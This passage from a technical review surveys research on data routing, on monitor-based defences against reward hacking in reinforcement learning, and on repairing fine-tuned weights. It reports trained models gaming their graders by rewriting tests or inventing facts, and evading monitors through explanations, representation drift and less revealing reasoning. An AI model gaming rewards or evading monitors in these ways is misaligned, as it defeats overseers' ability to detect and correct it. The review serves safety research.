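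Routing needs the gatekeeper to flag some examples of each kind of harm. If the gatekeeper flags none of the documents that contain a backdoor trigger, the deletable part has no advantage in learning the trigger, and the kept weights can learn it too. A developer therefore shouldn't apply the 0.7% figure to an attack that the gatekeeper doesn't recognize at all.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

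To test their method under more realistic conditions, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, but other articles also contained some biology. In each layer, the deletable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons.

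The experiment compared routing with two filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, while the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into a compute penalty. A penalty of 6% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 6% less computation. A high penalty is desirable only on biology, because the aim is to remove the model's knowledge of that subject while preserving the rest.

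| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | about 6% |

Routing removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. At any level of general knowledge during training, the routed model knew less biology than either filtered model. The filtered models finished with better general knowledge than an ordinary model because they trained on other articles in place of the biology ones. The routed model still had to process the biology text, and then lost what it had learned from it.

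For a developer who mainly wants to keep medicine and chemistry, the weak filter looks better than routing. It almost matched routing on biology, with much smaller losses elsewhere. Routing looks better if even the small amount of biology that gets past the weak filter is dangerous.

#### How quickly the knowledge returns

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology text and other text until it did as well on biology as the ordinary model. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal activations on a chosen subject.

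| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need about two-thirds as much text to restore the knowledge after routing, compared with less than a tenth as much after unlearning.

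The routed model started with slightly worse general knowledge, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge matched the routed model's. In this comparison, the routed model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that routing had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

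The models were also too small to usefully test for dangerous capabilities, so all these results measure how well the models predict text. Shilov and colleagues expect that a routed model could still use dangerous information given in a prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could.

### Whether routing is better than filtering

In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Cleo Nardo (2025) argued that developers should prefer routing because missed examples do less damage, a developer can serve several versions of one model by deleting different parts, and researchers can partly switch off a capability to see how the model uses it. The first reason drew on Cloud and colleagues' experiments with children's stories, where routing removed more than filtering whenever some labels were missing.

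Jack Sanderson replied that routing reduced performance on the text the developer wanted to keep, which would matter to companies building the most capable models. Sanderson pointed out that the main comparison used a very small model, and doubted that routed models would resist relearning as well as filtered ones. He accepted that routing is feasible more often, because labelling part of a dataset is much easier than labelling all of it.

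Another commenter questioned whether the dangerous knowledge would stay in the reserved part, since gradients passing back through it could also train earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues' method prevents this for flagged examples by setting the gradients of all kept weights to zero, but it can't do so for missed examples. Their Wikipedia results also resolve much of the doubt about relearning, although they confirm that routing makes training less efficient.

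#### Tests on larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on scale in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They pretrained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and gave each model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the shared weights.

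With complete labels, routing gave results close to those of filtering at every model size. For both methods, the gap from an ordinary model widened with scale on the removed subjects but stayed small on the others. Routing has now been tried beyond tiny models, although the largest models had only one training run each and 5 billion parameters is still far from the size of the most capable models.

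Roland and colleagues also trained 800-million-parameter models with half the labels missing. After filtering, the model's loss on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. After routing, it matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through. Routing was clearly better, but the model still learned a lot about the subjects that were supposed to be removed.

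Ward and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about reward hacking in reinforcement learning, applied routing to supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B. The data came from AI agents doing coding tasks, and in half the examples the agent had cheated the grader. The researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples and routed those to an added module. After they removed the module, the model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, even when prompted to cheat. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% and solved about as many tasks honestly.

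Without the prompt, most methods led to cheating on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so routing's advantage was much less clear. Each method also had only one training run. Ward and colleagues chose the labelled examples at random, which probably made the task easier than it would be with a real gatekeeper, whose misses tend to have something in common.

The choice therefore depends mostly on how complete the labels are. If the gatekeeper catches nearly all the harmful examples and the developer needs only one model, filtering is simpler and makes better use of computation. Routing is worth the added complexity and computation when the gatekeeper detects a type of harm but misses many examples of it, as long as the developer controls the training code and can reserve part of the model in advance.

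#### Serving several versions of a model

Routing can also save computation when different users need different capabilities. With four restricted subjects, filtering would require training a separate model for each of the 16 possible combinations. Roland and colleagues got all 16 from one training run by switching modules on or off. They could also increase a module's contribution gradually, which restored the model's ability in that subject without affecting general performance. This supports Nardo's suggestion that researchers could use partial removal to study a model.

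A developer may have to accept less complete removal to get a useful unrestricted version. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test, the model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before the deletion, because few of its weights had learned from biology articles. When the researchers reserved more neurons and let biology text update some shared weights, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. A hospital could get much more use from that unrestricted model, but the public version would retain more biology knowledge.

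Roland and colleagues don't know how instruction tuning or reinforcement learning after pretraining would affect the separation between modules. A developer could delete the restricted modules before this later training, but would then have to repeat the training for every version it wanted to serve.

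## Gating rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the trainee writes its own examples, so a gate that blocks one way of cheating can lead the trainee to another that the gate misses.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the trainee makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. A hack can therefore spread even after a gate reduces its reward, if that reward is still above the group's average.

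Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens for an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $q$ be the share of hacks among the accepted answers. In an idealized version of training with infinitely small steps, this share grows if and only if

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

where $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ are the directions in which the weights would have to move to make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely. The first term is positive if the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself, because a trainee that hacks more often also trains on more hacks.

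The reward alone can't show which accepted answers are hacks. Suppose the checker accepts two programs, one of which is wrong. The training record is the same whichever one is wrong, so making the first program rarer could suppress either a hack or a correct answer. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers. A gatekeeper therefore has to add information about correctness, for example by reading the responses or auditing some accepted answers.

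A flawed checker does not always lead to runaway reward hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds that overly lenient test suites did not make errors more common when they still separated right from wrong on average. But in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, so tests that work on average can still fail on particular tasks.

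### Four ways to treat a flagged attempt

Researchers in this area usually call the gating model a monitor. A progressive penalty subtracts an amount proportional to the monitor's score from the reward, while a thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount once the score exceeds a limit. Screening leaves the flagged attempt out of the update. Routing keeps the attempt's full reward but sends the update to an adapter (a small set of added weights) that the developer deletes after training.

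Suppose a coding problem gives a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The trainee makes four attempts: an honest solution, a hack that fools the tests, and two honest failures. The monitor scores the hack 0.7 and the other attempts 0.1, and the largest penalty is 3.0. The table shows the advantage of each attempt.

| Treatment | Honest solution | Hack | Each failure |
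|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Progressive penalty | +1.59 | +0.12 | −0.86 |
| Thresholded penalty | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Screening | +1.41 | None | −0.71 |
| Routing | +1.33 | +1.33, deletable adapter only | −0.67 |

Under the progressive penalty, the hack still earns a reward of 1.4, slightly more than the group's average of 1.25, so training makes it a little more likely. The thresholded penalty discourages the hack as much as an honest failure. Screening doesn't discourage the hack, but the honest solution is no longer compared with it.

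### Why accurate monitors fail during training

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared these treatments, except routing, in three environments where Qwen3-4B learned to hack its reward without prompting or preparation.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems | The trainee's code can replace the function that runs the tests |
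| Medical chat | Agree with a physician's answer, for a reward of 1.0 | Agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion still earns 0.5 |
| Biographies | Write accurate, detailed and readable paragraphs | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

Every experiment used ten random seeds, because hacking became frequent in some runs but not in others. In the coding environment, a run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct answers, or if the trainee came to solve less than half as many problems as before training.

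Wong and colleagues used two kinds of monitor. The first was a probe, a small classifier that reads the trainee's internal activations. They trained it on examples of deception unrelated to the coding tasks. The second was a judge, the much larger Qwen3 235B, which read and scored each response. On coding responses collected beforehand, the probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. When they used these monitors to apply thresholded penalties, most runs still ended in hacking, and the trainees solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the flaw.

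Accuracy alone doesn't explain these failures. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that were at least as accurate, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving what the trainee learned.

A real monitor's errors can have a pattern that the trainee learns to exploit. Suppose a monitor misses every hack that comes with a plausible explanation, and these make up a third of all hacks. Those hacks keep their full reward, so the trainee learns to explain its hacks, and the monitor's recall falls toward zero. If the monitor instead missed a random third, the trainee could not avoid detection by changing its style.

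In the experiments, explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks in runs without a monitor and 29% in runs with the judge. But the features Wong and colleagues identified were only weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so they account for at most a small part of the evasion.

Checking the results with another judge isn't a safe remedy. In three training runs against Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses.

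A stronger judge can help, but an ordinary accuracy test may not show which judge is stronger. In a test before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 4% of other responses. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge then solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse. Developers should therefore compare judges in short training runs as well as on a fixed set of responses.

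### When honest work earns more than hacking

The rewards in the coding environment show how good a monitor has to be. Let $r$ be its recall, $f$ its false positive rate (the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags), and $s$ the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. A successful hack earns 3.5, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 plus another 3.0 if it is correct. The monitor subtracts 3.0 from whatever it flags. The average rewards are then

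$$\text{hack}=3.5-3r, \qquad \text{honest attempt}=0.5+3s-3f$$

Wong and colleagues work this out for a monitor with 90% accuracy and a trainee that solves about 35% of problems. Hacking earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8, while honest work earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25. In general, honest work earns more when

$$r-f>1-s$$

At a solve rate of 35%, recall has to exceed the false positive rate by 0.65. The 90% monitor has a margin of 0.80.

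If the developer multiplies the penalty by $k$, the condition becomes $k(r-f)>1-s$. With a half-size penalty, the margin $r-f$ would have to exceed 1.30, which is impossible because recall can't exceed 1. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that low-weight penalties did not reduce hacking at all. The trainee kept hacking despite the penalties and didn't need to evade the monitor.

#### Why easier problems help

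The monitor needs a smaller margin when the starting solve rate is higher. Wong and colleagues' standard problems had a starting solve rate of 20%, which requires a margin of 0.80. An easier set had a starting rate of 49%, which requires a margin of 0.51. Qwen3 235B had a margin of about 0.64 before training, which was too small for the standard problems but large enough for the easier ones.

This can't be the whole explanation, because easier problems also reduced hacking when there was no monitor. Every unmonitored run on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average in the easy runs. Doubling the length of the easy runs made almost no difference, so the lower rate wasn't just due to the trainees having too little time to find the hack.

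The way GRPO compares attempts probably accounts for some of this. If a share $p$ of the attempts in a group earns the full reward and the rest earn only the reward for compiling, each successful attempt has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

A hack that is the only success among 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.87. If seven honest solutions also pass, the hack and the honest solutions each have an advantage of 1.00. The first few hacks therefore change the trainee much less on easy problems, where honest solutions are more likely to pass.

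Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the role of honest rewards more directly. They let Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B rewrite the tests. Both models tried this from the start, but their new tests usually rejected their own solutions, so they switched to solving the problems honestly. When that brought too little reward, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update, and lower limits brought the hacking back sooner. With easier problems and no limit, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B still returned to hacking.

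#### A weak monitor that worked anyway

The success of the simulated 70% monitor does not fit the rule. It has a recall of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3, so its margin is only 0.4. With a solve rate of 35%, hacking should earn 1.40 and honest work 0.65.

One possible reason is that the rule assumes every hack succeeds. Suppose a failed hack earns only the 0.5 for compiling, and the monitor flags it 30% of the time, as it does any other wrong answer. A failed hack then earns −0.4 on average. If fewer than about 58% of hacking attempts succeed, hacking earns less than honest work even with the 70% monitor. Wu and Tang's models often failed at first, so a weak monitor might discourage hacking before the trainee becomes good at it.

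The rule also averages over problems that the trainee can and can't solve. On a problem the trainee always solves, $s$ is 1, so the rule only requires $r$ to exceed $f$, which the 70% monitor easily meets. In a similar result for GRPO with an unreliable checker, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that wrong answers die out if the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. That analysis treats all wrong answers alike, but a trainee facing a real monitor can concentrate on the ones the monitor misses.

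Both explanations are guesses. A developer can use the rule to see whether a penalty is clearly too weak, but should still check what happens in training.

### How strong penalties teach evasion

If hacking still raises the reward despite a penalty, the penalty can be made stronger. Wong and colleagues measured a penalty's strength by dividing its average size by the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps. Setups with a higher ratio tended to have less hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. But the monitor's verdict also became a larger part of what the trainee was learning to improve, which increased the incentive to evade the monitor.

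A trainee can evade a probe in two ways. It can write hacks the probe already misses, or it can change its internal activations so the same text gets a lower score. Wong and colleagues call the second effect representation drift. To measure it, they ran the probe on the same response with the trainee's activations and then with the original model's, and subtracted the second score from the first. If the scores are 0.3 and 0.6, the drift is −0.3.

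Ordinary penalties were enough to cause drift, even though the trainee never received the probe's gradients. The trainee first learned to write hacks that the probe misjudged, and drift followed once hacking was common. The drift was strongest at the layer the probe read. Stronger penalties led to more drift, although the correlation was weak (−0.24).

Drift can also happen when the trainee never hacks. In one run, a very sensitive probe wrongly flagged about 60% of attempts at the start but almost none by the end, because the trainee's activations had shifted. Over the same run, the probe's recall on a separate set of hacks fell from 89% to 48%. The trainee's answers looked fine throughout, so a developer who checked only the answers would have kept relying on the probe without noticing that it had become worse at detecting hacks.

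Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model would prevent this kind of evasion, because training can't change the copy's activations. This would take more computation, and the trainee could still learn to write text that the probe misclassifies.

Penalties can also teach the trainee to stop attempting problems. A wrong but honest attempt earns 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5 if the monitor flags it, while a trivial program that doesn't attempt the problem earns 0.5 if the monitor doesn't flag it. When the monitor flags most of a group, GRPO therefore reinforces the trivial programs. With progressive penalties at twice the normal weight, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers of this kind.

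A trainee can also hide its intentions when it reasons in writing. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that penalizing signs of reward hacking in a model's reasoning could make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the hacking.

#### What screening fixes

Screening eliminated representation drift in the probe runs. A penalty pushes the trainee to avoid everything the probe flags, and the trainee can do this partly by changing its activations. Screening removes that pressure, which is probably why the drift disappeared. Screening did not stop the trainee from hacking in ways the probe already missed, because those hacks still earned full reward. In the runs with judges, screening had no advantage over penalties.

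Even a perfect monitor can fail if its definition of hacking is too narrow. When Wong and colleagues screened with the true labels, 4 of 10 runs still ended in hacking. They defined a hack as replacing the tests and getting the problem wrong, so a trainee that replaced the tests but solved the problem kept its reward, and training made replacing the tests more common. A developer who uses screening should have the monitor flag the forbidden action even when the answer is correct.

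*Countdown-Code* reports better results for penalties in an arithmetic game where the trainee can edit both its answer and the test. The correct-answer rate kept improving under a fixed penalty when the detector had access to the true result, because the trainee then had no undetected hack to use. Penalties also reduced hacking on two other sets of coding problems, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%.

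### What better monitor designs achieved

Wong and colleagues used the lessons from coding to redesign the monitors for medical chat and biographies. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. For the probes, they switched from penalties to screening.

| Environment and monitor | Change in hacking, original design | Change in hacking, improved design |
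|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

The table compares each design with unmonitored training. In medical chat, both improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the flaw. The trainee lost 1.2 points of medical accuracy with the probe and none with the judge.

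The medical probe was an inaccurate monitor. At its new threshold, it caught 75% of hacks in a test set but also flagged 48% of the other responses. Screening with such a monitor discards about half of the responses that aren't hacks, so it suits a developer who can easily generate more.

The biography probe performed poorly because the hacks changed. It caught 68% of invented biographies in a test set but only about 30% of those that appeared in training as hacking became common. The other changes didn't make up for this, and the easier problems and screening made its results slightly worse.

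The biography judge stopped the trainee from filling its answers with invented facts, but the trainee was still less accurate than one trained with a sound reward. Of the trainee's claims, 32% were verified, compared with 49% after training with the sound reward and 11% after unmonitored training.

Wong and colleagues chose the thresholds for these two environments using labelled examples of the hacks. A developer who doesn't know which hack to expect would have to set them with less information. The experiments also cover only one small model, which answered without written reasoning.

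### Discounting the reward with an internal direction

Wu and Tang's method, advantage modification, doesn't need examples of the hack. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than coding, in which one sentence takes an illegitimate shortcut and the other does not. They used 60 of the pairs to compute a "shortcut" direction, much like a persona vector, and an attempt's score $z$ is how far it lies along this direction compared with the rest of its group. The method changes the reward $R$ before GRPO calculates the advantages:

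$$R' = \begin{cases} R\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big) & \text{if } z>0\\ R & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is at least 0.5 whenever $z$ is positive, and Wu and Tang set $\alpha$ to 2. An attempt just above the group's average therefore loses its whole reward, while one just below it keeps everything, which is closer to a severe penalty with a threshold than to a gentle discount. At $z=1$, a reward of 3.5 falls to about −1.6.

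Wu and Tang compared it with a penalty from a judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku. The table shows how often the trained models hacked when they could rewrite the tests.

| Trainee | No gate | Judge penalty | Advantage modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | – | 18.1% |

The judge penalty also achieved most of the reduction in hacking, and neither method came close to eliminating it. But advantage modification preserved more skill. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems honestly after advantage modification, compared with 8.1% after the judge penalty and 15.2% after training without permission to rewrite the tests. Subtracting a multiple of the score, instead of scaling the reward, left Phi-4-mini hacking 64.8% of the time.

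When hacking was impossible during training, the method barely affected solve rates. That is surprising for such a harsh rule, so a developer should confirm it on other tasks.

The score comes from the trainee's own activations, so representation drift could weaken it as it weakened Wong and colleagues' probes. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction was almost unchanged after reinforcement learning, but the models they checked had not been trained against the score. Ruling out drift would require repeating the check on models trained with advantage modification.

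### Routing hacks into a deletable adapter

The other methods give the trainee an incentive to avoid being flagged. Gradient routing removes that incentive by leaving the reward unchanged. Ward and colleagues' GRAFT adapts gradient routing to reinforcement learning. It freezes the original model and adds two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. Both are active when the trainee makes its attempts. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, while flagged attempts update only the one to be deleted.

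A flagged attempt leaves one adapter unchanged, so Ward and colleagues double its update to compensate. Without the doubling, flagged hacks would spread more slowly than unflagged ones, and the trainee would again drift toward hacks that the monitor misses. As in earlier routing methods, they also train the kept part by itself, here in a separate environment with no known hacks.

The GRAFT experiment on *Countdown-Code* used Qwen3-8B and a monitor with a deliberate blind spot. The monitor caught every hack that replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed all other kinds. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B had seen some examples of hacking and hacked 4.7% of the time.

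With a penalty, the trainee stopped using the kind of hack the monitor could catch, but learned to use another kind on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the monitor's verdicts would have thought the model did not hack.

With GRAFT, the trainee used the detectable hack on up to 38% of attempts during training. After Ward and colleagues deleted the adapter, it hacked 1.6% of the time, and its honest solve rate was about 16 points higher than before training. When they trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still hacked on roughly 22% of attempts, so the low hack rate depended on the routing.

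They also compared GRAFT with screening, which they call filtering, in six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model. In one environment, the model answered simple questions and earned a bonus for adding any of four filler words. The monitor recognized three of these words, and penalizing their use taught the model to use the fourth consistently. Across the six environments, almost all the hacks that remained under penalties or screening were undetectable, while GRAFT reduced both detectable and undetectable hacks.

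GRAFT still hacked less when Ward and colleagues lowered the monitor's recall on detectable hacks to 50%, 25% and 10%, but it often learned the intended task less well than the model trained with penalties. In these toy tests, GRAFT also penalized the attempts that trained only the kept adapter, so the results don't show what routing would achieve by itself.

#### Why it works, and when it doesn't

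Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations. First, a trainee that already earns full reward from a detectable hack has little to gain from finding another. Second, if it produces an undetected hack, the deletable adapter may already make that hack likely, which leaves less for the kept adapter to learn. The third is absorption, which Cloud and colleagues proposed to explain why missed examples do less damage.

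The *Countdown-Code* result mainly supports the first explanation, since undetectable hacks never became common during training. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the kept adapter would avoid learning to hack if such hacks were common. In some of the toy environments, the trainee did produce undetectable hacks throughout, so something else must have helped there. But Ward and colleagues' weak evidence for absorption doesn't distinguish absorption from the second explanation.

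GRAFT can fail if the detected and undetected hacks have too little in common. In one toy environment, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect raised the final model's hacking rate to about 60%. GRAFT can also fail if the trainee comes to hack on every attempt, leaving no honest work to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better in that case because it made honest work more worthwhile.

Ward and colleagues chose environments where penalties were known to fail and used simple programs as monitors in reinforcement learning. When they changed *Countdown-Code* so that only half the problems allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. A developer has the strongest reason to use routing when the monitor recognizes some common hacks but probably misses related ones. If the monitor has no serious blind spot, a penalty is simpler and may teach the task better.

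## Correcting the weights and testing the model after training

After training, a developer can correct a model's weights by deleting a routed adapter, but only if they reserved the adapter before training. Other weight corrections can repair a model that someone fine-tuned without this preparation. A release test determines whether the provider may serve the model. Weight correction and release testing can both use the trained weights, so neither requires predicting how the data will change them, but both happen after the developer has paid for training.

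### Projecting the update onto a safety direction

Developers of open models often publish a base version, which has only had pretraining, and an aligned version that has also learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, treat the difference between the two as a safety direction. For each layer, they subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get a matrix $V$, then compute

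$$C=\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}, \qquad s=\cos(\Delta W,\;C\,\Delta W)$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the customer's LoRA update to that layer, and $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of $V$'s squared entries. If the similarity $s$ is below a threshold, $C\,\Delta W$ replaces the update. Otherwise the update stays as it is. The method needs both sets of weights but no data and no further training.

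Suppose $V$ is a 2 by 2 matrix with 0.1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so safety training mostly changed the first direction. An update of (3, 1) has a similarity of 0.95 and stays as it is. An update of (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.34. This is just below the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used in one experiment, so the update becomes about (0.1, 0.003).

An exact projection onto the first direction would have kept the 1. The faster formula also shrinks the 1, and shrinks it more when the base and aligned weights are closer together. Replacing a layer's update this way can therefore nearly delete it.

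This may explain the method's best result. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 95.76% of harmful requests. When Hsu and colleagues then projected every layer, the rate fell to 3.03%. That was the original model's rate, so the provider could have achieved it by not training the model at all.

In a better test, Hsu and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries and projected only 7 adapter layers, about 11% of the total. The rate fell from 45.45% to 8.79%, while the summary-quality score fell from 50.66% to 49.79%. The original model's summaries scored 34%, so the correction kept nearly all of the improvement the customer wanted. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they had to project about 35% of the layers. Adding trusted examples to the training data worked slightly better on that model, with a rate of 8.48% compared with 10.30% for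 projection.

#### How the training data changes the result

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tested Safe LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the results varied widely between files. The table shows the percentage of safe responses. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 prohibited requests that Qi and colleagues used.

| Training data | Test | Plain fine-tuning | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
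| Only harmful | HEx-PHI | 4.85% | 5.45% |
| Only harmful | AdvBench | 3.27% | 3.88% |
| Mathematics, harmful and trusted (9:1:1) | HEx-PHI | 73.94% | 76.36% |
| Mathematics, harmful and trusted (9:1:1) | AdvBench | 89.50% | 97.12% |

As with filtering, most of the safety on the mixed file came from the trusted examples, and Safe LoRA added only 2.4 points on HEx-PHI. Adding trusted examples to the all-harmful file raised Safe LoRA's AdvBench score from 3.88% to 61.35%.

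The paper attributes the failure on harmful data to how little such training moves the weights. That can't be the whole reason, because the similarity test compares directions, so an update ten times smaller would get the same result. The threshold may matter more. After the correction, the model's scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning were almost identical to those of the uncorrected model, which suggests that most of the harmful update remained. Hsu and colleagues avoided this by projecting every layer, but they knew the file was entirely harmful.

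#### Applying the direction during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, use the same difference between aligned and base weights as a regularizer. Their loss penalizes the part of the update that the projection would remove:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert (I-C)\,\Delta W\rVert^2$$

Training can then find weights that suit both the task and the penalty, whereas Safe LoRA changes some layers after training without checking how the others depend on them. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to classify news articles, with between 0% and 20% harmful data. On average, the model gave harmful answers to 21.5% of harmful requests after plain fine-tuning, 6.8% with Safe LoRA and 4.1% with AsFT. The classifier's accuracy was 83.8% with AsFT and 81.0% with Safe LoRA. The gap in harmful answers was larger on school mathematics, where the rates were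 56.0%, 36.0% and 14.4%.

It is less clear that the safety direction is responsible for AsFT's results. Yang and colleagues measured a cosine similarity with that direction of about 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.008 for random ones. Nearly all of any update is therefore perpendicular to the direction, so penalizing the perpendicular part may be much the same as penalizing distance from the original weights. Comparing AsFT with a plain distance penalty would settle the question, but their six comparison methods don't include one. If the two penalties are similar, AsFT would share the weakness that *Safety Anchor* found in distance limits.

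A provider without the base weights can still use either method. Hsu and colleagues obtained nearly the same results when they replaced the base model with an aligned model they had trained on harmful examples. Yang and colleagues used harmful data to find directions to avoid, which worked less well. With 10% harmful data, the harmful rate was 9.6%, compared with 4.0% for the standard version.

### Pruning or perturbing the weights

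Antidote and Panacea need harmful examples instead of a base model. They use these examples to find a weight change that should make harmful answers less likely.

#### Antidote

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, run about 2,000 harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and give each weight a score:

$$h_j = |w_j| \times \text{average size of the input to } w_j$$

They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero. A weight of 0.1 whose input has size 30 scores 3, so they zero it before a weight of 0.5 whose input has size 2, which scores 1. The step takes about two minutes and doesn't depend on how the customer's training worked.

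Huang and colleagues designed Antidote to be independent of the training settings because they found that defences during training weaken when the learning rate is high. On school mathematics, raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.001 increased the harmful rate from 52.3% to 77.3% under Lisa and from 53.5% to 68.8% under Antidote. Antidote's pruning was therefore less sensitive to the learning rate, but still affected by it.

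Pruning gives modest protection. When 20% of a film-review file was harmful, pruning 10% of the weights reduced the rate of harmful answers from 79.4% to 64.6%. Part of the reason the rate stayed high is that these models gave harmful answers 52.3% of the time even after training on clean data. Raising the share of weights pruned from 10% to 25% reduced the harmful rate further, from 64.6% to 57.0%, but also reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 80.1%.

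Antidote's control experiment casts doubt on whether it finds specifically harmful weights. The average harmful rate was 67.4% when the weights were scored on harmful examples and 68.5% when they were scored on harmless ones. The weights it removes are probably important for most kinds of text, which would also explain the lost accuracy.

#### Panacea

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Panacea*, started from the observation that adding random noise to a fine-tuned model makes it less harmful but also worse at its task. Panacea replaces the noise with a perturbation that raises the loss on harmful answers as quickly as possible:

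$$\varepsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the loss on a batch of harmful examples and $\rho$ is the size of the perturbation. If the gradient of $h$ is (3, 4) and $\rho$ is 1, the perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), and to a first approximation it raises $h$ by 5.

The provider adds the perturbation after training but has to prepare for it at every step:

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\Big[\nabla g(w)-\lambda\big(\nabla h(w+\varepsilon)-\nabla h(w)\big)\Big]$$

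where $g$ is the customer's loss. The term with $\lambda$ moves the weights toward a place where the perturbation will do more damage to harmful answers. Each step therefore needs two extra gradients, and Panacea can't repair a model that someone else has already fine-tuned.

Most of Panacea's benefit comes from the perturbation it adds to the weights after training. When 10% of the data in a mathematics file was harmful, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 45.8% of the time after plain fine-tuning, 44.3% after Panacea's training without the perturbation, and 20.1% with it. Accuracy didn't fall. A larger $\lambda$ reduced the harmful rate to 5.3% but roughly halved accuracy, from 16.7% to 8.7%.

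Wang and colleagues also compared all three corrections on models that their developers had already trained for safety. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers and the average accuracy across the models.

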